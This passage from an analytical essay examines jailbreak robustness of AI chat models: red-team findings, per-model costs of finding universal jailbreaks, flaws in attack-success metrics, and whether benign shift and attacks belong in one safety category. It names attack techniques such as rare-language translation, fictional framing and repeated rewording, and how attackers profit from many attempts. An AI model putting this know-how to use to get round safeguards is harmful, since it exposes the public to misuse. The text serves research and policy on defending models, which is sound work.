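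Protection also varies by subject. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the leader of UK AISI's red team, which tests models by attacking them, said that one model took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but about ten minutes for other kinds of harm. The institute suggests that some safeguards, such as extra monitoring models, cover only certain subjects, and that subjects with few harmless uses are easier to block.

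General ability alone does not seem to protect models much. In a public competition to attack AI agents, UK AISI found that models' scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in their robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes most of the differences to how much effort developers put into defences. This supports the agendas' premise that robustness needs its own research.

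Adaptive attackers have defeated many published defences. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's red team had got OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT to give hacking tips after about six hours. The team reports the problems it finds to companies so they can try to fix them.

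For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using automatic combinations of popular jailbreak techniques. It then measured how difficult the models were to jailbreak by estimating how much money an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject.

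xAI's Grok 4.5 was the weakest, at $58 for a jailbreak that worked in every subject tested and $24 for cyberattacks alone. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000. These figures assume an attacker who puts in little effort. For some models, expert attention increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

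GPT-5.6 Sol's result can be compared with its 59% refusal rate on OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreaks, which test the model's own tendency to refuse. The comparison is rough because the attacks were different, but it suggests that the classifiers and other layers around the model provided much of the protection. A developer who had followed only the 2016 agenda's advice to concentrate on how the model itself handles unfamiliar input would have lacked those layers.

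UK AISI does not expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and some developers will protect their models badly. It argues that strong safeguards on the most capable systems can still delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, giving everyone else time to prepare.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

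UK AISI measures attacks in hours and FAR.AI measures them in dollars, partly because success rates can be misleading. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and judged the responses in three ways. The table shows the average success rates for four of the attacks.

| Attack | No refusal phrase | Trained classifier | Language-model judge |
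|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Fictional scenario | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Repeated rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks by the first two measures and the least successful by the third. The researchers looked at 50 responses from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, neither refusing it nor helping the attacker. No judge is consistently stricter than the others, since the trained classifier never counted the fictional scenario as a success and the language-model judge often did.

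Some automated judges count many failed jailbreaks as successes. Mu tested one on 330 responses, none of which was an outright refusal. It agreed with human verdicts 85.5% of the time, but only 64.7% of the responses it counted as successful jailbreaks were successful according to people. The rest would have inflated the attack success rate.

The number of attempts matters too. In the main experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, repeated rewording beat the fictional scenario on one model by 64% to 32%, but the rewording attack could collect up to 25 responses for each request, while the fictional scenario got one. When the researchers allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the fictional scenario did better, by 66% to 16%. They also cut the rewording attack from five separate searches to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

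The researchers then sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any jailbreak, 100 times each. The language-model judge had counted no successes when Llama answered each request once. With 100 responses per request, it counted at least one success for half of the requests. One of the researchers read the responses and put the figure at about 42%, though without a formal standard. A model that refuses a request once may therefore still answer it when the user sends the same request again.

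Nguyen and colleagues recommend that researchers define success explicitly, check their judges against human verdicts, give competing attacks the same number of responses, and report how the success rate grows with repeated attempts. OpenAI's tests of Astra against adaptive attackers follow the last recommendation, but the company supplied both the attackers and the standard for judging answers.

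## Whether harmless change and attack belong in one category

### One formula for both problems

The best argument for putting harmless change and attack under one heading is that a single formula covers both. Let Q be a set of distributions that a model might meet in use. The developer looks for the model f that makes

max over q in Q of E_q[ℓ(f(x), y)]

as small as possible. This is the largest expected loss that any distribution in Q produces, and reducing it is the aim of the distributionally robust optimisation that Liu and colleagues describe.

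As before, the formula gives the average loss under benign shift if Q contains only p*, and the loss on the worst input if Q contains every distribution over the inputs an attacker may use.

Some sets lie between these extremes. In one method that Liu and colleagues list, which uses a measure called conditional value-at-risk, Q contains every distribution that makes no input more than k times as common as it was in the training data. Suppose a chat model's safeguard fails on 1 phrasing in 1,000, and each failure counts as a loss of 1. If k is 1, the distribution cannot change and the expected loss is 0.001. If k is 10, the worst distribution makes the failing phrasings ten times as common, and the loss rises to 0.01. If k is 1,000, the worst distribution consists entirely of failing phrasings, and the loss is 1. An attack is then an extreme shift, and a developer can work towards resisting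 it by training for increasingly large values of k.

Like importance weighting, this only works for inputs that occur in the training data. To cover other attacks, such as nonsense strings, Q has to include distributions over nearly everything a person could type, and nobody can calculate the maximum over a set that large. Developers estimate it by attacking the model themselves, which shows that the worst case is at least as bad as their most successful attack, though their failed attacks don't rule out a worse one.

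The formula also doesn't specify who, if anyone, chooses q. Under benign shift nobody does, so preparing for the worst distribution in Q is a precaution, and it may make the model worse on more likely distributions. When there is an attacker, preparing for the worst distribution is realistic because the attacker is trying to bring it about.

The formula also doesn't show how q changes over time. It allows for an attacker who has studied a particular model, because the maximum depends on f, but developers keep updating their safeguards and attackers learn from each update. A developer who trains a filter on last year's jailbreaks reduces the loss on a distribution that attackers may already have abandoned, partly because of the filter.

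### Repeated attempts

Suppose again that 1 phrasing in 1,000 defeats a safeguard. Someone who sends a single harmful request in ordinary words has a 0.1% chance of getting the forbidden answer. Someone who tries 1,000 phrasings, each chosen independently at random, gets it at least once with probability

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

The table shows how the chance of at least one success depends on the failure rate and the number of attempts.

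| Phrasings that defeat the safeguard | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% | 0.02% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts down to 1%, the developer has to cut the failure rate a hundredfold. Someone who asks only once would hardly notice the improvement.

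Real attempts are rarely independent. Suppose the 1,000 phrasings fall into 100 groups of ten, and all the phrasings in a group succeed or fail together. The attacker has in effect made only 100 attempts, and the chance of success falls to 9.5%. The safeguard's reliability may also vary by subject. If it fails on every phrasing for one subject in 1,000 and on none for the rest, a user who keeps asking about a single subject still has only a 0.1% chance after 1,000 attempts. Deng and colleagues' translated requests show some correlation, since trying nine languages succeeded less often than it would have if the attempts were independent. The 63% figure is therefore probably too high for an attacker who guesses at random.

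An estimate of an attacker's chance of success that assumes blind guessing is too low for an attacker who learns from the answers. A bicycle lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 combinations, and a thief who guesses will usually need hundreds of attempts. If each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief needs at most 27 turns, nine for each dial. A chat model can give away information in a similar way when it refuses one version of a request outright but partly answers another.

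An attacker also has to find a working prompt only once. After that, the relevant failure rate is the model's rate on that prompt, which is close to 1 for the attacker and for anyone who receives a copy.

Developers can respond by limiting the number of attempts. If a company closes any account after 20 suspicious requests, each account has about a 2% chance of success, and the attacker needs 50 accounts to get back to a 63% chance. This does not help with benign shift, because a Bengali speaker who sends 20 requests is not searching for one that makes the model fail, and closing her account would only add to the harm.

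### Intention and adaptation

The attacker in these calculations is dangerous because it can search and adapt, an ability that usually goes with bad intentions but can occur without them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among people but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars. The other cars are not designed to cause harm, but they react to what this one does. The trading systems in the 2010 Flash Crash also reacted to one another.

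Conversely, some people with bad intentions do not adapt. They copy a jailbreak from a website and give up when it fails. A company can collect these prompts and measure how often they work, much as it would measure a speech recogniser's errors on a new accent.

Intentions are also hard to see. Two people may send the same harmful question in Bengali, one from curiosity and the other because he has heard that the safeguard is weaker in that language. The model receives the same text from both and should respond the same way. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that casual users sometimes send adversarial inputs out of curiosity or for amusement, as happened with Tay.

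Developers have good reason to treat harmless change and attack together when training a model, because safety training has to deal with the text, whatever the sender's motive. The sender's motive and persistence matter more when developers test the model and decide how to respond to a failure.

### Safety and security as disciplines

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other industries have long distinguished safety from security. According to Qi and colleagues, safety work mainly tries to prevent a system from harming its surroundings, while security work protects the system itself from hostile outsiders. They add that safety engineers tend to think about accidents and security engineers about opponents.

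Researchers in the two disciplines can disagree about how much a jailbreak matters. Qi and colleagues mention critics who dismissed jailbreaks because the bomb-making advice they produced was naive and impractical. From a security point of view, the safeguard has still failed, and studying that failure helps developers prepare for models that will give better advice. The critics' argument has weakened since 2024. UK AISI has found that jailbroken systems answer nearly as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

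Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, argue for dividing the two fields by intention, and illustrate this with two ways to protect a message. A checksum is a short number that the sender calculates from the message and attaches to it. If noise on the line alters the message, the number will almost certainly no longer match. But anyone can calculate a checksum, so an attacker who alters the message can attach a new one. A message authentication code also depends on a secret key, which only the sender and receiver have, so an attacker cannot produce a code that matches the altered message.

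Lin and colleagues therefore put distribution shift under safety and prompt injection under security. Yet their example partly supports the 2021 agenda, because the authentication code, which solves the harder problem of detecting tampering, also detects accidental noise. A tool designed only for noise does not solve the harder problem. Chat models have no obvious counterpart to the code's secret key, since their safeguards have to judge requests from strangers.

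### Evidence of safety

A developer can test for benign shift with a random sample of requests from ordinary use. If 3,000 requests produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, because a rate that high would produce at least one failure in 95% of such tests. The evidence holds as long as people keep using the model in the same way.

A random sample of requests gives no assurance against attackers, because they do not choose their requests at random. Qi and colleagues explain that security researchers look for the worst case, and that a single successful adaptive attack can largely discredit a defence. If testers find no successful attack, they have shown that their effort was not enough to break the defence, and a new method may make that result out of date.

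This makes it difficult to apply ordinary safety standards to jailbreaks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites an international standard that defines risk by the probability and severity of harm to people. Experts can partly judge the severity of a jailbreak by reading the answer. The probability depends on how many people want that answer, how long they keep trying and what they learn from one another, so past failures predict it poorly.

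Nearly all safety training fails by the standards of security research. Qi and colleagues think dismissing it for that reason would be a mistake, because it reduces accidental harm. They describe safety training as reducing a model's average loss on a fixed set of harmful requests, which prepares it for people who ask directly. They recommend judging such measures separately with and without an attacker.

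In a 2019 paper on image classifiers, Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich argued for measuring robustness to ordinary corruption separately from robustness to attack. They found that a defence which attackers had already learned to bypass could still help a classifier cope with ordinary corruption. Two years later, the 2021 agenda, which Hendrycks co-wrote, put both problems under one heading. This did not contradict his earlier position, since problems under one heading can still be tested separately, but the agenda did not call for separate results.

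Confusing the two standards can also mislead governments. Qi and colleagues give the example of watermarks, hidden patterns that identify text or pictures as the work of an AI system. A watermark helps people recognise such material when nobody has tried to hide its origin, but a determined person can remove it, for instance by rewriting the text. Qi and colleagues say policymakers write rules suited to the first case and expect them to work against deliberate removal as well.

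### Responsibility for a failure

The law may treat the two kinds of failure differently even when the model gives the same answer. According to Qi and colleagues, an American company that released a model with no safeguards could be liable for the harm it caused. If the company had followed best practice and a user bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's actions broke the causal link between the company and the harm. The company could also argue that the industry had no established practice for stopping such attacks. Qi and colleagues stress that this area of law is unsettled.

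Attackers also make it riskier to disclose weaknesses. When the United States considered helping other countries with nuclear technology, it often found safety methods easier to share than security methods, because sharing security methods could reveal weaknesses in its own systems. This precedent fits chat models only partly. A company can safely announce that its speech recogniser struggles with an accent. But if it announces that a chat model's safeguards are weak in Swahili, it warns Swahili speakers and also tells attackers which language to use.

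Rules written to prevent accidents may not make anyone consider attackers. American medical device makers already had to manage risks under a general quality regulation, but the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and a 2022 law required it. Qi and colleagues conclude that risk management must explicitly name protection against both accidents and attacks, however people define the terms. This is an argument against leaving attackers out, as the 2016 agenda did, and against assuming that a broad word like "safety" or "robustness" will make people consider them.

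### Classifications that keep the two together

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) put distribution shift and adversaries under robustness four years before the 2021 agenda did. The paper presents small grid worlds in which a learning system, called an agent, moves from cell to cell to earn rewards. Each world has a visible reward and a hidden score for what the designers want. The agent faces a specification problem if the two differ and a robustness problem if they are the same. Shift and adversaries both count as robustness problems because the agent has the right goal but something makes it harder to reach.

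Leike and colleagues tested the two separately, and the tests reward quite different behaviour. In the distribution-shift test, the agent learns to cross a lake of lava, then meets a version in which the bridge has moved by one cell. It can succeed by watching where the lava is or by keeping as far from it as possible. In the adversary test, the agent chooses between two boxes, and a "foe" who has observed its past choices puts the reward in the box the agent seems less likely to open. The agent's best strategy there is to choose at random, which would work very badly in the lava test.

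A "friend" in another room also predicts the agent's choice, but puts the reward where the agent is likely to look, so the agent should be predictable there. Leike and colleagues still wanted one algorithm that could learn to do well in every room. They pointed to research on simpler problems of repeated choice, where some algorithms cope with both random and hostile rewards. Grouping harmless change with attack can therefore encourage useful research even if no single strategy works in every case.

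Jailbreaks involve both specification and robustness problems. Mismatched generalization looks like a robustness problem, while competing objectives look more like a specification problem because the conflict is in the training objective itself.

In 2018 DeepMind, the company behind the gridworlds, divided AI safety into specification, robustness and assurance, as Analytics India Magazine reported. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later used the same categories and defined robustness as keeping a system within safe limits "even in unfamiliar settings". A companion CSET brief discusses adversarial inputs under robustness as a particularly challenging type of input, so this scheme puts attacks in the same category as harmless change.

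The categories overlap. DeepMind (2019) listed robustness to small changes in the input as one specification a system might have to meet, alongside safety constraints and predictions consistent with the laws of physics.

The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a Singapore AI Safety Institute report with more than 100 contributors, including Hendrycks, also defines robustness to cover both unfamiliar and adversarial inputs, and gives a jailbreak as its example. But the report has a section on adversarial robustness and none devoted to ordinary change, which appears in scattered places such as a call for safety tests in many languages. A section on testing starts with both "black swan" events and malicious users, then deals mostly with attacks and with groups of AI agents that interact badly.

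The Singapore report's emphasis on attackers reverses that of the 2016 agenda, for good reasons. The report covers only general-purpose systems, so it leaves out self-driving cars, the 2021 agenda's main example of rare events. It also cites a competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on 19 AI systems. Even so, a reader who relied on its section headings might think robustness was only about attackers.

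### Classifications that separate them

Microsoft's *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (2019) divides failures into unintentional ones, such as distribution shift, reward hacking and harmful side effects, and intentional ones, such as attacks that alter a model's inputs or training data. This division keeps much of the 2016 agenda together but splits the topics under the 2021 agenda's Robustness heading. It suits a company that has separate staff for software faults and for break-ins.

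The 2025 taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, so it has no place for benign shift, such as bad weather, which involves no attacker. The institute's general 2023 framework for AI risks treats safety and security as separate qualities of a trustworthy system. Qi and colleagues note that it refers developers to fields such as transport and healthcare for guidance on safety, and to the institute's own cybersecurity guidance for security.

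Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) classifies harm by who intends it. Misuse is when a user deliberately gets the system to do harm, and misalignment is when the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not want. Other categories cover mistakes and harm that arises from many parties interacting. A jailbreak belongs mainly under misuse, and benign shift mainly under mistakes. This scheme groups people who attack the model with people who use it to hurt others, whereas the 2016 agenda's footnote on security and abuse kept them separate.

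Dividing problems by whether the goal was right helps a researcher decide what to change in training, while dividing them by whether someone caused them on purpose helps a company decide whether to repair the model, investigate a user or do both.

Funders have separated harmless change from attack when deciding what to pay for. Qi and colleagues report that the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems included rare events and unfamiliar settings but explicitly excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". The 2021 agenda's Robustness section covers both kinds of research. The US military's research agency, DARPA, had a separate programme on defending AI systems against deception. A researcher who wanted to study whether one kind of robustness leads to the other might have had trouble fitting the project into either programme.

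### What the shared heading gained and obscured

Putting harmless change and attack under one heading gave attackers a clear place in a safety agenda. Qi and colleagues observe that the 2021 agenda, unlike the 2016 one, treated many security problems as part of safety. Machine-learning researchers who read it for its account of rare events would also have read about realistic attackers.

The shared category also brought together problems with overlapping remedies. For both rare events and attacks, Hendrycks and colleagues recommended simulated and artificially varied training data, and suggested that systems adapt during use. They recognised that an attacker could corrupt a system through the same learning that lets it adjust to changes in its surroundings. A developer who thought only about harmless change would have seen adaptation as an obvious improvement.

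The heading may have obscured the importance of an attacker's persistence. The 2021 agenda has no counterpart to the calculation for 1,000 attempts, discusses limited queries only briefly, and deals with malicious users separately, under Monitoring. An attacker's chance of success depends on how many attempts the company allows and whether it notices them, as well as on the model, but a reader could easily conclude that robustness was a property of the model alone.

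Later work on language models suggests that including attackers in the agenda was not enough. Qi and colleagues say that early red-teaming seldom used the kinds of attack that security researchers commonly considered. They also searched Meta's 2023 report on its Llama 2 models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of attacks on AI. Word counts are crude evidence, and neither finding shows that the 2021 agenda caused the neglect. Developers might have paid even less attention to attackers if the agenda had left them out.

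Grouping harmless change with attack was reasonable as a list of what a model should withstand, because the same weakness can harm an unlucky user and help a determined attacker. It was less helpful as a guide to testing. Hendrycks and colleagues could have kept the heading and asked researchers to report both how often each safeguard fails in ordinary use and how much effort a skilled attacker needs to defeat it.
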